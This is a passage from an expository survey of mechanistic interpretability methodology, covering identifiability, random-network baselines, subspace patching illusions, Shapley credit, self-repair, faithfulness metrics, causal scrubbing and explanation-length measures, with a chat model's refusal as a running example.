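*Causal relevance* is also different from *causal role*. When researchers silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, yet after permanent damage to the same region the bird soon recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts other circuits downstream, so it is not a clean test of what the region itself does. (Transformers have a similar complication, because later components can partly make up for an ablated attention head.)

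Suppose changing the score in the refusal example does change how often the model refuses. The score might carry the judgement that a request is harmful, or it might only trigger the wording of a refusal. Counting refusals alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Another test is to change the score and ask the model whether the request is harmful. Its answer should change if the score carries the judgement, but stay the same if the score only triggers the wording.

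Even a correct list of roles leaves out how the parts depend on one another. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, activity on both sides of a region in its motor cortex predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. It took both experiments to show that each side can hold the plan by itself and restore the other. In a chat model, one component might recognize dangerous content and another might recognize that the request is for a novel. We could know both roles without knowing whether one component feeds into the other or whether their effects simply add up.

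Hu and colleagues have three more principles:

- *Measurement affects the result.* Patching can give different answers depending on how the researcher alters the input and which metric they use.
- *The choice of unit is a hypothesis.* In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can decode features of an animal's task even after they exclude the neurons that individually respond to those features. Someone who studied only single neurons would miss this.
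- *Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the choice of unit.* Sparse autoencoders from separate training runs can learn different individual features that occupy much the same subspaces. Credit would then belong to the subspace rather than to any one feature.

The principles are useful for deciding what to test next, but they rest on examples and do not establish how much evidence is enough at each step.

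### Several explanations can pass the same test

In statistics, a model is *identifiable* if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the evidence leaves only one candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a tiny example in which it does not, and refusal can serve to illustrate it. Let $X$ be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if not. Components $A$ and $B$ each copy $X$, and the model refuses if at least one of them is on:

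$$A=X,\qquad B=X,\qquad Y=A\lor B$$

A standard test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the output stays the same. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ all pass, because either $A$ or $B$ is enough to give $Y=X$. Choosing the smallest circuit would exclude $\{A,B\}$, the only one that includes the whole mechanism, and leave $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tied. No impartial preference for simplicity can break the tie, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable.

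The researcher can distinguish between $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ by switching off $A$ and $B$ separately in the intact model. When only $A$ is off, the model still refuses harmful requests because $B$ is still on. If $A$ alone were responsible for refusal, the model would comply, so this result rules out $\{A\}$. Switching off only $B$ rules out $\{B\}$ in the same way, which leaves $\{A,B\}$.

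The general definition has three ingredients: a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network, a set $\mathcal E$ of explanations that the researcher is willing to consider, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The expected error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer according to } e)\big]$$

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in $\mathcal E$ has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has decided to ignore. Widening $\mu$ solved the problem above. When many probes or dictionaries fit the same activations, the usual remedy is to narrow $\mathcal E$, for example by selecting for explanatory virtues such as simplicity. If several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

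Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations of trained networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logic gates in different ways, for instance as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". A full explanation has to specify which gates the network uses and which neurons implement them.

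Many researchers look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. One study tested this strategy on a network with six hidden neurons by running every possible sub-network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each in which every neuron's activation consistently matched the output of some logic gate, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

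Other researchers choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. They commonly measure success by *interchange intervention accuracy*. They patch the activations that supposedly represent one of the algorithm's variables and count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. Both achieved perfect accuracy, with 159 ways of matching their variables to neurons.

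The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one way to match an algorithm to neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, though the reduction levelled off after four gates. A bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 circuits that passed in its last few layers alone, and joining any of them to the untouched earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network.

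These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. The whole network counts as one of its own circuits, and adding a harmless neuron to a working circuit can produce another, so the 85 circuits are not 85 separate theories. XOR also has only four basic input cases, so the tests can rule out few circuits. A language model's far more varied inputs could rule out more, but it also has vastly more components that could be redundant, and nobody can enumerate its circuits to see which effect is greater. However one counts circuits, two different algorithms still pass perfectly, so a perfect score need not identify the algorithm.

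### Random networks as a baseline

A finding may also have nothing to do with what the network learned. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

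The salmon's counterpart in interpretability is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test based on this idea. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomized copies of it. If $T$ is the method's score on the trained network and $T_b$ its score on copy $b$, then

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

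With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Three experiments applied the test to probes, and the results varied considerably.

The most striking result came from probing BERT, a language model from Google, for sentiment on 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on the random copies, although the later layers showed a trend towards doing better. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only those on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies.

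The third experiment used probes on the small model Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained model's token vectors, so the comparison tested what the later layers add. A probe on the token vectors alone had an $R^2$ of about 0.45, meaning that it accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, $R^2$ was about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network.

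These results do not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. Words such as "awful" are in the input, and random layers preserve enough of the input for a probe to detect them. Guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what the network has learned. The same could happen with refusal, because requests that a chat model refuses tend to contain different words from those it answers. A probe might predict the trained model's refusals quite well from a random network's activations.

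Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the normal trained model;
- the model before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
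- the same, except that the model kept its trained token vectors;
- a control in which every token received a new random vector each time it occurred.

The control removes any stable connection between words and activations, so automatic labels should fail on it. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 sampled features from each autoencoder. It then used each label to judge whether marked words in a text had activated the feature. The score was the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

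In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the label scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The autoencoder also reconstructed activations from the trained and randomized versions with similar accuracy. The label scores differed more in the smallest models, and earlier work had found that such scores separate trained from random single-layer transformers.

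The features themselves differed between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in the random ones they mostly kept responding to one token or a few. One feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "trainers" whether the word meant tennis coaches or running shoes. Such a feature is easy to label, and the label can score well even though the model has learned nothing about either meaning. Some features in the trained model were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels, which almost never happened in the random versions.

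The result from Heap and colleagues means that a high average label score is very weak evidence that a dictionary reveals what a model has learned, though they do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. How widely a feature's activations spread across different tokens is better but still rough evidence, since a feature can respond to many words without being useful to the model.

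### The subspace patching illusion

Interventions can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, identified a problem with patching a single direction instead of a whole component. To patch from input $A$ into input $B$ along a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher computes

$$a_B^{\text{patched}}=a_B+(p_A-p_B)\,v$$

where $a_B$ is the activation vector on $B$, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two inputs' scores along $v$. If the output then changes as it would for $A$, it is natural to infer that the model uses $v$ to carry the relevant information. A three-neuron network shows why this can be wrong:

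$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3=x$$

The network outputs the number it receives, and only the third neuron passes it to the output. The first neuron also holds the number but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

Patching an input of 5 into an input of 3 along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, changes the hidden layer from $(3,0,3)$ to $(4,1,3)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot1+3=5$. Patching the third neuron would give the same output, but here the third neuron has not changed. The patch switches on the second neuron because the first neuron's value differs between the two inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the second neuron's route to the output a *dormant pathway*.

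They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, where the relevant information is which of the two names comes first. They used distributed alignment search, which optimizes a direction so that patching it has the desired effect on the output. Patching the direction it found in one layer of neurons reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, whereas patching the entire layer increased it by 8%.

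The layer has 3,072 neurons, but the matrix that reads from them has only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity cannot affect anything later in the model. Makelov and colleagues then removed the part of the direction that lay in these dimensions, and its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They also found a direction in the residual stream with an effect of 140.7%. An effect above 100% means that, on average, the model scored the wrong name above the right one. A similar removal reduced this effect only to 127.5%. The residual-stream direction therefore deserves credit for carrying the order of the names, while the direction in the neuron layer deserves very little.

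Whether a direction counts as used or dormant depends partly on how one describes the network. In the three-neuron example, rotating the coordinates can make the misleading direction look like the real one. The GPT-2 result could also mean that the layer contains two subspaces that both carry the information and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because, to explain their results, it would have to happen in layer after layer.

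Wu and colleagues, who had used distributed alignment search in their own work, replied in 2024. One of their arguments, as Méloux and colleagues report it, was that the directions the method finds remain useful even if they activate a dormant pathway, because researchers can still use them to predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute goes away once both sides are clear about what the explanation is for. This is largely right, but it does not make the two claims equal. The direction explains a good deal about how the model responds to the patch, but a normally inactive pathway explains nothing about how the model keeps track of the names when nobody interferes. Researchers would likewise need to check that a direction optimized to change refusals uses a normally active pathway before counting it as part of how the model ordinarily refuses.

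### Does a method that works need a guarantee?

Wu and colleagues' reply can be extended to identifiability in general. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability, who judge methods by measurable success on chosen tasks, see little need for a unique explanation. Chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero helped grandmasters, probes can predict whether statements are true, and researchers have changed whether models refuse requests by intervening on a single direction. On this view, such results matter even if other explanations would have fitted equally well.

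Joshi and colleagues answer that success in one setting does not guarantee success in another. The effect of editing a model's knowledge can disappear when someone rephrases the question, steering can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and probes can fail when the data change. Several explanations may fit all the original tests and still make different predictions about a new case. An identifiability result lists the assumptions under which a method recovers the right structure, so a user can check them in advance and know what kind of failure to expect if one is false. Likewise, success on one of the pragmatists' tasks is informative about a larger goal only if it rules out explanations that would fit the task but fail at the goal.

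The sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. It provably recovers those concepts, up to their order and scale, if they vary in enough different combinations. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method cannot separate them. The refusal direction could have the same weakness. If every harmful request in the data used to find it is also rude, the direction may combine harm with rudeness. It would then probably miss polite requests for dangerous help, and the remedy would be to add such requests to the data.

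This is a good reason to study which concepts vary together in the data, but a less convincing reason to require the guarantee of every method. The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, and these may be as hard to check in a deployed model as the method's performance. It also covers only whether the method recovers a concept, so researchers still need interventions to find out whether the model uses that concept. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing under varied conditions partly meets the need for reliability, and they have not yet shown that their framework can predict failures.

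They also suggest that different uses need different degrees of identification. A probe that warns when a model is about to refuse can work with any rescaled or mixed version of the underlying concepts, as long as a straight boundary still separates refusals from other answers. Steering needs the correct subspace for the concept, and editing one piece of a model's knowledge requires isolating it from all the others.

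## Dividing credit among parts and measuring how much is explained

We can know which components take part in a behaviour without knowing how to divide the credit among them. Suppose a chat model refuses a harmful request while two components, $A$ and $B$, are active. Let $v(S)$ be the probability that the model refuses when only the components in $S$ are active. If $v(\varnothing)=0$ and $v(\{A,B\})=1$, the total credit to divide between $A$ and $B$ is 1.

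In the OR arrangement discussed earlier, either component is enough to produce the refusal, so ablating one at a time changes nothing and the two effects add up to 0. In an AND arrangement, the model needs both components, so ablating either one stops the refusal and the effects add up to 2. In both cases the effects should add up to 1, the total credit available.

The usual remedy is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game. One switches the $n$ components on in every possible order, notes how much the behaviour changes when component $i$ joins, and takes the average:

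$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

In the OR case, $A$ adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after $B$, so its value is ½. In the AND case, it adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is again ½. The shares now add up to 1, but they are the same for both mechanisms, and they would also be the same if each component raised the probability of refusal by ½.

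| Arrangement | Gain from switching on $A$ alone | Loss from switching off $A$ alone | Shapley value of $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| AND | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Simple sum | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley values don't help someone decide whether stopping the model from refusing requires disabling one component or both. They are more useful for weighting parts that clearly belong together. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses them to divide an attention head's effect among its queries, keys and values, the quantities that determine where the head attends and what it copies. Exact calculation is feasible for these three parts, which have only eight combinations, but not for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, which have $2^{144}$. Shortcuts require assumptions about how the parts interact. *MinShap* (2026), for example, assumes that if a module has no effect alongside some set of active modules,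 it will still have none when more modules are active, which is false for AND arrangements.

The two middle columns of the table do separate the mechanisms, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) build a method on this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Most circuit discovery uses *noising*, which patches activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on a normal one. *Denoising* does the reverse. Noising recovers ANDs and sums in full but can miss parts of an OR, while denoising recovers ORs and sums in full but can miss parts of an AND. A connection that only noising finds therefore belongs to an AND, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR, and one that both find belongs to a sum. This works only if the two procedures are equally sensitive. In the language models they tested, ORs typically joined backup paths for one function, while ANDs joined paths for different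 functions that were all necessary.

With more than two components, even the interactions become hard to summarize. For a pair, the score $v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})+v(\varnothing)$ is −1 for OR, +1 for AND and 0 for a sum. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) shows how such scores fail when the output is 1 exactly if an odd number of three inputs are 1. Knowing any two inputs leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the whole effect comes from the three inputs together. Some standard indices then give every pair a score of zero, and others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of plus or minus ¼.

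Their alternative gives each component three numbers. *Uniqueness* is the smallest gain it brings in any context, *redundancy* is its gain alone minus that smallest gain, and *synergy* is its largest gain minus its gain alone. Component $A$ gets $(0,1,0)$ in the OR case, $(0,0,1)$ in the AND case and $(½,0,0)$ in the sum. Aghilar and colleagues tried this on ten heads from GPT-2, few enough to test all 1,024 combinations, and distinguished redundant backup heads from pairs that work only together. The three numbers describe credit better than a single share does, but they depend on the contexts where each component adds the most and the least, which may never occur in normal use.

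### Self-repair

Redundancy of this kind is common in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's *direct effect* is what its output adds to the score of the model's top answer while everything else stays fixed. Its *total effect* is how far that score falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers' outputs change. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

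When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, later layers partly compensated. A later attention layer often contributed more, and some late layers of neurons that normally push the top answer's score down did so less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing this compensation.

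Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single heads on ordinary text:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Many heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair on average over a million tokens. The self-repair was incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

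Some of this happens without backup components. Before computing the final scores, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling magnifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They also describe *erasure*. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The first component's credit could be 1 or 0.3, depending on whether one counts its own output or its net effect.

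The clearest case of real backups comes from GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating the three main name-copying heads changes the right name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

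Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can score the same as an irrelevant component on any measure that examines components one at a time in the intact model. Their method ablates each candidate with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. It identified the eight backups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the area fell to about 0.40, so the method was detecting more than general disruption.

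Shapley values do badly here too. A main component with a dormant backup has the same $v$ as two components in an OR arrangement, so the backup gets half the credit for an answer to which it contributed nothing. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the ones that compensate after the ablation. That depends on what is being explained. The main heads deserve nearly all the credit for an ordinary answer, while the backups deserve much of the credit for the model still answering correctly after the main heads are ablated.

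Self-repair also makes ablation scores hard to compare across models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, break down the damage from ablating name-retrieving heads exactly:

$$H=D-R-B-N$$

$D$ is the contribution removed, and $H$ is the harm that reaches the output. $R$ is what the model regains because *copy-suppression* heads, which lower the score of the retrieved name, now lower it less. $B$ is the net response of all other components, and $N$ is the effect of rescaling. For example, when ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, $R$ was 0.32 and $B$ was 0.51, out of a total repair of 0.97.

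They then compared Pythia models of different sizes at the same damage, $D=0.5$. In the 410-million-parameter model, repair was about 0.55, so the right name ended up slightly further ahead than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 was left unrepaired. A researcher who judged the heads by ablation alone would call them useless in the small model and important in the large one, although the lost contribution was the same in both. The comparison covers only one task, but it is a good reason to report direct and total effects together.

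### Loss recovered, faithfulness and completeness

Many researchers want one number for how much an explanation covers. A common choice is the fraction of *loss* recovered. A language model's loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. The researcher replaces a component's output with what the explanation predicts and computes

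$$\frac{L_{\text{baseline}}-L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{baseline}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 and the replacement raises it to 3.3. If the baseline sets the component to zero and has a loss of 9.0, the explanation recovers 5.7 out of 6.0, or 95%. If the baseline uses the component's average output and has a loss of 4.0, the explanation recovers 0.7 out of 1.0, or 70%. If the baseline is a cruder explanation with a loss of 3.4, the score is only 25%. The explanation is equally good in all three cases. The score is also an average, so a small error on every token can produce the same score as complete failure on a few important ones.

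For circuits the usual measure is *faithfulness*: the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

$$f=\frac{m(\mathcal C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the right answer's lead over the wrong one for the circuit $\mathcal C$, the whole network $\mathcal N$ and the network with everything ablated, $\varnothing$. Others simply divide $m(\mathcal C)$ by $m(\mathcal N)$. With leads of 3 for the circuit, 4 for the network and 2 with everything ablated, the simple ratio is 75% and Mueller and colleagues' version is 50%.

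A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism, as $A$ alone does in the OR case. *Completeness* is meant to catch this. In its original form, the circuit and the full network have to go on behaving alike when one removes any part $K$ of the circuit from both, so that

$$D(\mathcal C\setminus K\,\|\,\mathcal G\setminus K)$$

stays small, where $\mathcal G$ is the full network and $D$ measures the difference between outputs. In the OR case, removing $A$ from both exposes the omission of $B$. Testing every $K$ takes too long, so many researchers just remove the whole circuit and check that the behaviour collapses. Chen and colleagues point out that this cheaper test has a blind spot of its own: in the AND case, removing $A$ is enough to stop the refusal, so a circuit without $B$ passes.

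The whole network passes both tests, so researchers also prefer small circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This is an easy test to pass, because it only rules out the possibility that any set of that size would do.

The score depends heavily on how one ablates. The researchers who found the indirect-object circuit, the heads in GPT-2 Small that supply the name in sentences like the one about Anna, reported that it recovered 87% of the model's lead. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. They ablated connections instead of whole heads, used activations from another prompt instead of averages, or ablated at every token position instead of only those outside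 the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that ablated connections at specific positions, which best fits the original hypothesis, had a median well over 100%.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the leads first gives $2/2.5$, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Miller and colleagues found a similar gap for the real circuit, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Because a good average can hide large errors in opposite directions, any report should include the spread across prompts.

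Miller and colleagues' most instructive test used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary when its activations are replaced with those from another input, because the position information stays intact, but essential when they are set to zero, because that information is lost. Three automatic methods had seemed to miss part of the "true" circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

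The choice of ablation therefore partly determines what is being explained. Zero ablation of the indirect-object circuit tests whether the circuit also contains whatever makes the model output a name at all. Ablation with averages from similar sentences tests only which name the model chooses, given that it outputs one. Neither method is wrong, but the 87% figure can't be interpreted without knowing which one it refers to.

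Mueller and colleagues respond by fixing the prompts and their altered counterparts in advance. They also separate two aims that had both been called "faithfulness". The first is to find components that help the model perform, measured by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. The second is to match the model, including the parts that work against the right answer, measured by the area between that curve and 1. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size would score 1.2 on the first measure, where higher is better, and 0.2 on the second, where the ideal is 0.

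The benchmark's second track tests methods that look for a particular variable in a model's activations. Distributed alignment search did best on this track, and sparse-autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that teams in a later competition based on the benchmark improved on the earlier results in both tracks, and that nonlinear methods brought substantial gains in the second. However, the scores still depend on the chosen prompts and ablations.

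### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit contains the right parts, but not whether those parts do what the researcher thinks. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes a stricter test that replaces activations in every way that should preserve the model's performance if the hypothesis is true.

Its example is a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part $A$ checks whether the first number is above 3, part $B$ checks whether the second is, and part $D$ combines them with OR. A further part, $C$, supposedly does not matter. The test then works backwards from the output:

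1. Pick a reference input, say $(5,6,7)$. Both checks succeed, so $D$ should represent "true".
2. Pick another input on which $D$ should also represent "true", such as $(8,0,4)$. Here only the first check succeeds.
3. For $A$, use an input that agrees with $(8,0,4)$ about the first number, such as $(4,1,9)$. For $B$, use one that agrees about the second, such as $(2,3,5)$. Where $A$ or $B$ supposedly ignores a number, take that number from a random input.
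4. Give $C$ its activation on a random input.
5. Compute the output from this mixture, and repeat with many reference inputs.

If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should hardly change. The researchers report the result as a percentage, with the normal loss at 100% and the loss after shuffling the correct answers at 0%.

They applied the test to a small transformer that judges whether brackets are balanced. Their account of what three heads contribute scored 88% or 84%, depending on which details they added about how some of the heads work, and 72% with all the details together. More specific claims permit more replacements and so have more chances to fail. In a two-layer model, the textbook account of induction heads scored only 35%. The score rose to 86% when they revised the account so that the head matches three tokens in a row instead of one and takes in more information from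 the first layer.

But passing the test does not prove a hypothesis. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot distinguish them. A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving out a part of the model that hurts performance. For example, if the omitted part holds back a useful shortcut, scrambling that part can make the shortcut look more effective than it is in the real model.

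Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, has since described the main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led the team to stop working on it a few months later. He still considered the metric the most reasonable available, and thought few researchers adopted it because it was a nuisance to implement and made their explanations look bad. According to another comment under the post, the metric had worked well for explanations of toy models, including ones that do modular addition. That fits Shlegeris's view that faithful explanations are out of reach only for larger models.

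### Charging for the length of an explanation

Two measures avoid giving full marks to a complete copy of the model by counting what the explanation costs.

One measure is the length of a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues developed compact proofs, the accuracy guarantees that Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated highest. Gross's team trained small transformers to output the largest of $k$ numbers. With 64 possible numbers and $k=4$, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Instead of running the model on all of them, a shorter proof uses the mechanism, in which the attention head attends most to the largest number and then copies it. The proof then only has to check how much more the head attends to larger numbers than to smaller ones and how reliably it copies. These checks can run over pairs or triples of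 numbers instead of whole lists, and there are only 262,144 triples.

Across 151 trained models and 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter guarantees.

The drawback is that a proof has to cover the worst case. If ten small, unexplained errors could each shift a score by 0.1, the proof must cover the case where they all shift it in the wrong direction, for a total of 1.0. Independent random errors of that size would typically add up to about 0.3. In a deep network, these allowances add up until the guarantee is useless, even if the explanation is good.

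The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, gives up the guarantee. *Formal Verification, Heuristic Explanations and Surprise Accounting* (2024) adds up two quantities in bits, where an event of probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation}$$

Suppose a tiny network has four binary inputs and outputs 1 in all 16 cases. If each output was equally likely to be 0 or 1, describing all the outputs takes 16 bits. Suppose also that the output combines two units, $A$ and $B$, each of which copies or flips one input, and that a randomly built network would be equally likely to combine them with AND or OR.

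- *The network uses OR.* This fact costs 1 bit. Each output is now 1 with probability ¾, so the 16 outputs cost $16\log_2(4/3)\approx 6.6$ bits. The total is about 7.6.
- *The network uses OR, and $B$ is the opposite of $A$.* The OR again costs 1 bit. That $B$ reads the same input as $A$ has a probability of ¼ and costs 2 bits, and that it has the opposite sign costs 1 more. The output must now be 1, so nothing else is surprising. The total is 4.
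- *Here is a list of all 16 outputs.* The list costs 16 bits, so it explains nothing.

The second account has the lower total because its 3 extra bits remove 6.6 bits elsewhere. This measure comes closer than any percentage to the ordinary sense that a good explanation makes something unsurprising without merely restating it. But the totals depend on what one counts as a randomly built network. That was stipulated in the example, and there is no obvious choice for a trained language model. The bits are therefore more useful for comparing two explanations under the same assumptions than for measuring how much of a large model anyone has explained.

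### What a high percentage is worth

In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), sceptics argue that recovering 80% of a large model's performance is weak evidence of understanding, because most of the improvement over a crude baseline comes from simple patterns, such as grammar and common phrases, that small models also learn. Measured from such a baseline, GPT-2 Small is most of the way to GPT-4. If the baseline's loss is 10, the small model's 3.5 and the large model's 2, the small model recovers 6.5 out of 8, or 81%. An explanation with a similar score might cover nothing that the large model can do and the small one cannot. By one rough estimate in the dialogue, explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5, and the sceptics suggest a standard of around 99% for large models.

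The reply is that the important differences between models are spread unevenly. GPT-4 may get a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, and explaining those could be valuable even if the overall percentage explained is low. Some of the missing performance may also come from ablations that put the model in states it never normally enters. The example under discussion was a copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small. One account of the head recovered 77% of its effect on ordinary text, but a more specific account recovered only 30–40%. Defenders of the copy-suppression account had looked through cases where the head mattered and found almost only variants of the same behaviour.

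The sceptics are right about average scores on ordinary text, particularly when the goal is to rule out dangerous behaviour, which could lie in the last few percent. Blaming the ablation method for the gap is a weak reply unless another method closes it. Their argument is much weaker against a narrow claim, such as what one head does or why a model gives a certain kind of answer, provided the baseline already includes everything that is easy to explain.

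One suggestion in the dialogue would turn this into an experiment. Researchers would choose a task on which a large model is far better than a small one, work out how the large model does it, and add that explanation to the small model. If the small model then closed 80% of the performance gap, all of that 80% would reflect ability that only the large model had before. This would also meet Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding, which is being able to apply knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

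## Bottom-up explanation: from components to behaviour

A bottom-up explanation has to specify the units into which the researcher divides the network, what each unit does, and how the units connect, and then derive the behaviour from these. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly the same steps for its method, but ends with experimental validation instead of a derivation. An explanation needs both. The derivation shows what the model should do given its parts, and the experiment tests whether it does. Researchers can easily leave out the derivation, because a diagram of labelled parts can look like an explanation even when nobody could predict the behaviour from it.

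### The indirect-object circuit

The head that copies "Anna" in the earlier example belongs to a circuit in GPT-2 Small that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The head alone does not explain why it attends to "Anna" rather than "Tom", but the rest of the circuit does.

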